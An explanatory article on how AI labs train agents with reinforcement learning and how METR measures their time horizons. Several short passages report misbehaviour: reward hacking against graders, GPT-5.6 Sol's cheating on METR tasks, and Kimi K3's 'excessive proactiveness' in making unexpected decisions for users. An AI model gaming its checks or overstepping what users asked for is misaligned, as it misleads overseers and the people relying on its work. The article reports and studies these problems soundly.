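# Training AI agents to plan and to judge their own work: what labs reinforce and how well it works

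## How rewards train a language model to act

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. AI companies now train models for this work with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, say the current wave of this training began with o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added longer tasks, such as repairing software or filing reports in office applications. These tasks seem to require planning, memory, some ability to predict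 what an action will do, and the ability to tell finished work from unfinished.

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Most of the public technical detail comes from labs that release their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and from academic experiments, often on smaller models. Labs that keep their weights private may well train their models differently.

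### The agent loop

Suppose a coding agent gets a bug report that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The software around the model, its harness, runs the tools and returns their output. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), the harness offers shell commands, search utilities, a command that replaces a range of lines in a file, and a submit command that ends the attempt. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a typical attempt as locating the relevant files, reading them, editing, testing and revising. So the agent searches for the date-handling code, opens the file, changes a line, runs the tests, gets an error, changes another line, and submits when the tests pass. The full record of the attempt is its trajectory. The harness doesn't enforce the order of these steps, and the model decides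 when to submit, so it can hand in broken code if it misjudges its own patch.

Researchers treat the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choice under incomplete information. The state is everything true of the environment at one moment, including every file and running process. The agent receives only observations, first the bug report and then the printed output and exit codes of its commands. An action is a command, together with any reasoning the model writes before it. Golubev and colleagues write the history at step t as h<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>), alternating observations and actions, and the model's policy as π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), the probability of each possible next action given that history. The reward is 0 at every step before the last,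 where it is 1 if the patch passes the validation tests and 0 if it does not.

The hidden part of the state can be very large. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent at Apple on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and payment apps whose state can reach 30 million tokens of text. Each attempt used at most about 32,000 tokens, so the agent had to choose what to look up.

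Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly dealt with single responses. As Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, answering a single prompt is a one-step decision problem, with one state, one response and one score. An agent takes many steps, where each action changes what it observes next and an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

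### The stages of training

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, comes first and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

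Material of that kind contains almost no examples of an agent at work, and the sequences are too short to hold a whole software project. Mid-training addresses both problems by continuing next-token prediction on documents that are longer and closer to the intended use. For *K2-Horizon*, this stage took about 1.9 trillion tokens, with sequences growing to 512,000 tokens. At the chip company NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) measured what mid-training contributes to coding agents in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Their mixture was mostly natural software data, such as repositories and proposed code changes, plus about 10% recorded agent attempts. They trained one model on 500 billion tokens of it, then gave that model and a copy that had skipped this stage identical later training. The mid-trained model solved 64.5% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark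 of real bug reports, compared with 60.7% for the copy. In a smaller run without the agent records, the gain from mid-training was under one percentage point.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most recipes, in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories. Reflection used a short round of it on its open-weight model Beam to establish response formats and tool-call syntax and to seed reasoning behaviour (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Golubev and colleagues had a similar aim. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formed commands. They ran it ten times on each training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, which raised its score to about 20%.

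Reinforcement learning then raised the same model's score from 20% to 39%. These 2025 results came from a modest budget. By contrast, Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on 10,500 processors. The median attempt lasted about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took longer than an hour.

The order of the last two stages varies. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning directly to its mid-trained flagship model, producing five specialist models for areas such as search and tool use. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned that model on demonstrations to repair remaining gaps. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternated between the two stages. They fine-tuned the model, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on its own best outputs, and applied reinforcement learning again. A skill in the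 finished agent could therefore come from any of several stages, which makes it harder to tell what the rewards did.

### Environments, tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning needs an environment for the model to act in and a way to score the outcome. Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects. For the calendar bug, the environment is a copy of the program's repository at the faulty version, an operating system and the tools. A task adds a prompt and a grader. The grader here is a test suite, but for other tasks it might be a script that compares a spreadsheet with a reference solution, or another language model that marks the work against a rubric. The boundary between environment and task is loose in practice, and many coding environments hold only one task.

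Building a sound grader takes care. Reflection's engineers start from a real change in a software project's history and require the tests to fail before the change and pass after it. For tasks in a command-line terminal, a reference solution must get full marks in all five runs, and a script that does nothing must score zero in all five. The tests can still reject a valid fix because it differs from the original programmer's, so Reflection has a model look for reasonable alternatives that the tests would reject. They may also accept an incomplete fix, which allows reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. Flaky tests, which give inconsistent results on the same code, are another common problem. Golubev and colleagues repeated each task's tests 50 times and dropped any task with inconsistent results. After this and other filters, 7,249 of 21,336 tasks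 remained.

All this costs money. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000.

### From a score to an update

A score of 1 or 0 means little until there is something to compare it with. Passing the tests on an easy bug is no achievement, and passing on a hard one may be worth a great deal. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should be going. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second model. It runs several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group:

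A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the attempt's reward, and the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage, A, determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages the attempt.

Say the model makes eight attempts at the calendar bug and one succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight values sum to zero. Other results for the same group of eight look like this:

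| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as written out in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some code, such as a worked example in a course by the company Hugging Face, divides by one less than the group size. With that divisor, the lone success gets +2.47 and each failure gets −0.35.

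The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. It excludes tool output, which the model did not write. A clipping rule limits the step by removing the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful agent spent six commands in the wrong file before finding the right one, the update reinforces the detour as strongly as the fix. This error can average out only over many attempts, in which detours also appear in failures.

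If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues discard such groups, and Reflection screens out tasks that its model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even at 3%, all eight attempts will fail about 78% of the time, so hard tasks need large groups. Partial credit also helps. The Apple agent's reward was the fraction of a task's tests that it passed, so one failed attempt could score higher than another. A length penalty can also separate failed attempts, but it then trains the model only to fail sooner.

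Dividing by the standard deviation is the more questionable half of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues at Apple found that their agent did better without the division.

### Horizon, context length and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that get mixed up in discussions of long tasks. A task's horizon is the number of sequential steps it takes to complete. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take in at once. Memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available for later ones.

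Horizon, context length and memory can vary independently. Fixing the calendar bug might take 60 commands, which is a fairly long horizon, but still fit into a short context if the harness keeps replacing old output with summaries. A model with a very large context has no memory of yesterday's repair if every session starts blank. An assistant that stores a user's preferences has memory even if it never does a job longer than two steps.

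Training with a longer context does not fully solve the problem of long tasks. Golubev and colleagues trained an agent first with a context of 65,000 tokens, then with 131,000 tokens and twice as many permitted turns, and also changed other settings. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but its scores on two sets of newer problems changed little, from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other.

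### Pass@k and the limits of a final score

Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers report more than one success rate. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate pass@k for one task from n attempts with c successes, one takes 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts out of n; the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only failures. For the calendar bug, with one success in eight, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 50%. (The similar-looking pass^k counts only tasks solved in all k attempts.)

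The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 shows how unevenly a model's successes are spread across tasks. Golubev and colleagues' final agent had a pass@1 of 39.0% and a pass@10 of 58.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, ten tries at 39% each would have solved over 99% of them. Instead, it solved some tasks repeatedly and failed all ten attempts on about four in ten. GRPO gets no learning signal from tasks on which every attempt fails.

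The grader in the calendar example scores only the submitted patch, not whether the agent had a plan or good grounds for thinking it was finished. Agents can still pick up some useful habits from such a reward. Chen and colleagues at Apple trained an agent on only 24 scenarios with a reward for task completion. Over the run, it consulted documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Reflection reports that Beam "organically developed" the ability to break problems down, although the company had already seeded reasoning behaviour through fine-tuning. However, looking things up and persisting are simpler than planning, and a single score carries less information about each step as the number of steps grows. This raises the question of whether a model can learn to plan and to judge its own work from a grader that scores only the result.

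## Which abilities AI labs say they are training

AI labs mostly organise reinforcement learning by type of work, such as coding or web search. In their technical reports, they usually mention planning, memory and self-correction as aims or as strengths they claim for the finished model, and rarely score these abilities separately. A lab can therefore say it trained its model to plan even if its grader checks only whether the model's code works.

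Several reports give enough detail to tell the difference. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model for long software projects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two DeepSeek models that can take in a million tokens. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, describes its Kimi models in *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026). Despite its name, *K2-Horizon* is unrelated to Kimi. It comes from the K2 Team, which released its training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model.

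A lab can train an ability by rewarding it separately from task success. It can also teach the ability through example trajectories, through instructions in the prompt, or by choosing how much the model sees of its earlier reasoning. Or it can reward only task success and expect the ability to develop because it helps the model succeed. The table gives examples of each.

| Ability | Reward of its own | Examples, prompts or reasoning format | Left to task success |
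|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | – | Synthetic trajectories (*Kimi K2*); planning data in pre-training (*K2-Horizon*) | Agent training in *GLM-5* and *Kimi K3* |
| Decomposition (splitting a task into subgoals) | Temporary bonuses for delegating subtasks (*Kimi K2.5*) | A prompt for maximum effort (*DeepSeek-V4*); delegation data (*K2-Horizon*) | Later training in *Kimi K2.5*, as the bonuses shrink to zero |
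| Memory | – | Earlier reasoning stays in view (*GLM-5*, *DeepSeek-V4*) | Attempts of up to a million tokens (*Kimi K3*) |
| Causal modelling (predicting what an action will change) | – | – | Implicit at most |
| Self-correction | – | Trajectories that contain mistakes (*GLM-5*) | Agent training in *GLM-5* |
| Self-evaluation (judging whether work is right or finished) | Judging answers (*DeepSeek-V4*); abstention (*K2-Horizon*) | A prompt to stress-test the reasoning (*DeepSeek-V4*) | – |

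### Specialists for domains

DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then combines more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and the specialists score every token. According to the newsletter writer codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot did something similar for Kimi K3, training nine models, one for each pairing of three domains (general, agentic and coding) with three levels of reasoning effort. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot says it organised training by ability, but the abilities it lists are knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work.

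The K2 Team's five specialists cover search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. Abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks good grounds, is the only item on any of these lists that resembles an ability in the table.

Labs probably divide the work this way because results are easier to grade than plans, and a result doesn't reliably show whether the plan behind it was good.

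### Planning and self-correction

Zhipu makes the most explicit claim, describing its new agent training algorithms as "specifically optimized to improve the model's planning and self-correction capabilities". But the formula has no term for planning or self-correction. The update is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and the reward is a single score for each attempt.

Most of the new features of the algorithms deal with long attempts. Agent attempts vary greatly in length, so processors sit idle if they all have to wait for the longest attempt to finish. Zhipu avoids the wait by running generation and training on separate processors. But training then updates the model while attempts are still under way, so the beginning and end of a long attempt can come from different versions of the model. The team discards attempts that began too many versions ago and ignores tokens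 whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. It also leaves out attempts that failed because the test machine crashed.

These methods make it practical to train on longer tasks, which presumably require agents to plan more and fix more mistakes. If that is what Zhipu means by optimizing for planning, its claim depends mainly on the tasks. The company built more than 10,000 software engineering environments from real bug reports and feature requests, across thousands of repositories and nine programming languages, and added thousands of command-line tasks. For web search, it removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries, or that an early agent solved in a few steps. The remaining questions should require a series of searches, though an agent might still answer them through persistence rather than planning.

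Zhipu cites GLM-5's performance in running a simulated vending-machine business as evidence of long-term planning. GLM-5 finished the year with $4,432, the most of any open model in Zhipu's comparison, but planning is only one of the things that affect the final balance.

Example data gives labs a more direct way to show a model what a plan looks like. Moonshot says in *Kimi K2* that long-term planning is rare in natural data, so it generates synthetic trajectories. The K2 Team includes planning material much earlier, in pre-training. The largest of its five released data collections, at 8.37 of 21.6 terabytes, combines planning with reasoning, games and rewritten text, so its size doesn't show how much planning material the model saw. To teach self-correction, Zhipu keeps mistakes in its example trajectories but does not train the model to imitate them.

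Other statements suggest that some abilities emerge without being trained directly. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". The subtitle of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) refers to "emerging agentic capabilities". Moonshot trained this web research agent entirely by end-to-end reinforcement learning, starting from one of its existing models. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through this training. It took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot credits reinforcement learning across domains and effort levels with "compositional generalization", the ability to combine learned skills in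 new ways.

The rise in Kimi-Researcher's score is good evidence that rewards improved the agent as a whole. Better planning, better search queries or more persistence could each have raised the score, so the rise doesn't show which of them improved.

### Decomposition and self-evaluation

Splitting a task into subtasks is the ability with the clearest reward of its own. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can act as a coordinator that hands subtasks to other agents, a set-up called Agent Swarm. During training, the coordinator receives a bonus reward for creating these subagents and another when they complete their subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero, so that by the end of training it rewards only the overall result.

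In the system prompt for its models' "Think Max" mode, DeepSeek instructs the model to "comprehensively decompose the problem", test the logic against edge cases and adversarial scenarios, and write down the alternatives it considered and the hypotheses it rejected. DeepSeek also trained this mode separately, with its own length penalty and context size. Some of the careful behaviour users see in this mode may therefore come from the instruction, and some from the training.

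Self-evaluation gets more direct attention, because labs need a way to judge work that no test suite can mark. The traditional solution is to train a separate model on human ratings to score answers. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that model with a generative reward model, which is a language model that uses rubrics and reasons about an attempt before scoring it. The same network does the tasks and judges the attempts, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both abilities. DeepSeek reports that the method gives robust scores and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

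This is the strongest example of a lab training judgment itself, but the judge marks attempts with a rubric, which an agent fixing the calendar bug doesn't have. The agent has to decide which checks are worth running and when the evidence is good enough to submit its fix. Skill at marking may help with those decisions, but the judge's good scores don't show that it does.

A model that grades its own work could also learn to produce answers that it rates highly. Moonshot has used a model's critiques of its own output as a reward since Kimi K2. With K2.5, it extended model judges to coding and search agents, in addition to checking the result, and it uses several alternative rubrics to make the judges harder to game. Zhipu finds that such judges are harder to exploit than reward models that output only a number, but that their scores vary more. Moonshot's criteria include helpfulness, level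 of detail, appearance and instruction-following. These all describe the output the user receives, so even this more detailed reward does not score the agent's plan.

The K2 Team's abstention training is closer to teaching an agent to judge its own work, since the model has to recognise when it should not answer. Moonshot also suggests that reinforcement learning on images improved K2.5's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. But the figures it gives are accuracy scores, such as a rise from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and accuracy can rise without any improvement in calibration.

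Other rewards may discourage self-checking. To reduce computation, Moonshot developed Toggle, a method that alternates between two training phases. In one, the model can reason up to the maximum length. In the other, a correct answer is rewarded only if it fits within a token budget, which applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. When Moonshot applied Toggle to an earlier reasoning model, output shrank by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance, and the model repeated its verifications much less often. Moonshot calls those repeated checks redundant, and the benchmark scores mostly support that description. But Toggle could do harm on tasks where a second check occasionally catches a serious error.

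### Memory and causal modelling

Labs train memory mainly through the format of a task. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all keep a model's earlier reasoning in its context during long agent tasks, so that it doesn't have to work out the same things again. The model can come to depend on this. Moonshot warns in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that output may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass back all the earlier reasoning.

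Harnesses also provide memory. According to codepointer, the K3 training harness has interchangeable modules for memories, context management, tools and subagents, and different groups of tasks use different combinations. The model therefore practises with several memory arrangements, which should make it less dependent on any one. Codepointer mentions no separate reward for storing the right facts.

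Causal modelling has the least support in the labs' statements. An agent would benefit from predicting, for example, that changing a date function will break another part of a calendar program, but the training objectives that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot describe don't reward correct predictions of this kind. Zhipu's agent training also excludes tool output from the update, so the model sees the error message after a command but isn't trained to predict it. If the model gets better at foreseeing consequences, the improvement must come from other stages of training or from the fact that foresight helps it finish tasks.

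### Habits that labs try to prevent

Training on long tasks can also produce unwanted behaviour. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations and attributes it to the emphasis on long, challenging tasks in training. When the model encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Rewarding finished work could plausibly have this effect, because an agent that stops to ask a question hasn't finished the task. Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the prompt.

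The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks led its small models into repetitive loops. It added a short training stage for its models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, using pairs of preferred and rejected outputs drawn from the models' own loops.

Some rewards are designed to discourage cheating. According to codepointer, K3's training includes writing fast code for graphics processors. The grader compares the code with expert versions for correctness and speed, and penalises shortcuts such as storing inputs for reuse or lowering numerical precision. Web development projects receive no reward if they fail to build or if the model fakes the product.

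### What labs buy

The market for environments gives some indication of what the companies that keep their weights private are training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups, newer AI labs and frontier labs, nine by call and nine in writing. Their newsletter was published by early February 2026, and they expected the market to look quite different within a year, so the prices it reports in particular may be out of date.

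Coding remains a major source of demand, and buyers now want tasks that look more like an engineer's working day, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as a test suite. Office work is a major growth area, with tasks such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table and updating customer records, often inside a copy of a commercial application. The quality of these training environments varies a lot. One lab researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy imitations of websites.

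Interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks. One founder expected agents to do whole jobs that run across several browser tabs and end with a submission. The open-weight labs also emphasize long software projects in their reports.

Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking, according to one interviewee. A founder said that these tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other capabilities. These are the impressions of two people. The K2 Team found that, for its models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, coding training worked better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics, which suggests that mathematics can transfer to coding. It could still transfer poorly to office work, where the agent has to find its way around an unfamiliar application.

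A very complex software task can cost $20,000, well above the usual range, though this is rare. Environments have prices of their own:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

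Exclusive rights raise the price of a task by a factor of four or five. Even so, the computing power for training often costs more than the task. Mechanize, a company that Barber and Denain cite, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap task with a faulty grader may waste computing worth more than the task's price.

Spending on training environments is large but well below spending on computing. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

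At the interviewees' typical prices, 10,000 software tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. Some labs avoid part of this cost by making environments automatically. Zhipu used a pipeline that installs each repository, works out how to run its tests and writes the code to read the results. An agent writes some of Zhipu's command-line tasks from web pages and revises each one until it passes a validation script. Moonshot works on a still larger scale, with a total of 51 million sandboxes (isolated machines for an agent to work in) across K3's training and evaluation, started from about 1.5 million disk images, according to codepointer.

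Difficulty matters to buyers as much as subject. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least about 2 to 3% of the time, but one suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to solve the impossible ones as it improves. A lab might retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Another researcher wanted tasks that share skills, so that practice on one would help with others. This was the closest any interviewee came to asking for general abilities such as planning.

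A lab that buys an environment can use it for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or as a source of successful trajectories for a model to imitate. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber those for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Another supplier's founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Sellers often can't see how a customer uses an environment, so they may not know whether their tasks are used to reward an agent for finding its own plan or to give it a finished plan to copy.

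## How planning and autonomy are measured

Evaluators mostly measure agents on whole tasks. The results show how long or difficult a task an agent can finish, and how often, but planning is only one of the factors that affect them.

### Human working time as a yardstick

The best-known measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. By mid-2026 the suite had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

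The procedure, as METR gives it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on every task, has reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's results against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is:

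P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)<sup>β</sup> has to equal 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4<sup>1/β</sup>. If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, its 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5. METR publishes both horizons. It doesn't publish one for 99%, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

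The number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project.

METR doesn't count a batch of short jobs as a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and the agent has to keep track of what it has tried. That makes the time horizon more relevant to planning than a count of finished jobs. But an hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of dependent steps. Agents often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, so a task that takes a person four hours may require only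 a few decisions from the model.

### The latest estimates

Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. They now seem to be growing faster.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
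| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or more than 270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra advised against taking the central number literally. METR warns that its 2026 suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

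METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports two scores for the same runs: 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR has sometimes had to assess new models without a time horizon. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. On a more open-ended research task, METR saw the model make poor choices, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success and prioritizing the wrong information. These observations bear more directly on planning than the pass rate does, though they come from a single task. METR (2026) also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2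 was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

In November 2026, METR released results from a larger suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Including longer tasks therefore makes the comparison with human times somewhat less reliable, since fewer of the tasks have been timed with a person doing them.

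METR also added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, but they test whether a model can choose a worthwhile direction when no program can check the choice, which the rest of the suite mostly doesn't test.

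### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate appears more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because a task that many people fail is longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

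A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and finds that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how to interpret the progress of older models, because Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption at the task lengths that matter for recent ones.

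A larger doubt is whether METR's time horizons hold for work outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

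Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general index of model capability, so they aren't METR's measurements of those models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a quarter of workplace requests fail because of a missing password or an unclear instruction, the agent can't reach 80% at any length, however well it plans. Still, METR's own findings are consistent with Naam's. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

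### Succeeding every time

Anyone who leaves an agent to file expense reports every night will care less about pass@k than about pass^k, the share of tasks it completes in all k attempts. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is p<sup>k</sup>. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight in a row is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%. (The same multiplication, applied to the steps within one task, is a common argument for why long tasks are hard.)

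For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) divided by C(n, k). If a later version of the calendar agent fixes the bug in seven of eight attempts, its pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%, even though its ordinary success rate is 87.5%.

Over a whole benchmark, pass^k depends on how failures are spread across tasks. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average is 50% and its pass^8 is about 33%, almost all from the tasks it never fails. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of only 0.4%. The first model is far more useful to someone who can learn which tasks to give it.

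### Sources of a good score

Even a reliable agent may owe its score to something other than planning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) cites research showing that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from inadequate tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. A model can reproduce a leaked solution from memory without planning a fix.

An agent with no overall plan can also get a good result by trying many things. If the environment returns a score after every change, the agent can keep whatever raises the score and drop the rest. Its final score could match that of an agent that chose the right approach at the start.

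The harness may do some of the planning as well. Many harnesses keep a to-do list, summarise old output and pass errors back to the model in a usable form. Chen and colleagues say that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. METR tests harnesses on a small set of development tasks before the main run, so its time horizons describe a model together with the harness METR chose for it.

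### Looking inside the attempts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these contributions in *Beyond Final Scores*. The researchers, from the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of long engineering and research jobs. Each task gives the agent two to 12 hours to improve something that works but performs poorly, such as slow code. The grader scores the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. The 756 attempts cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

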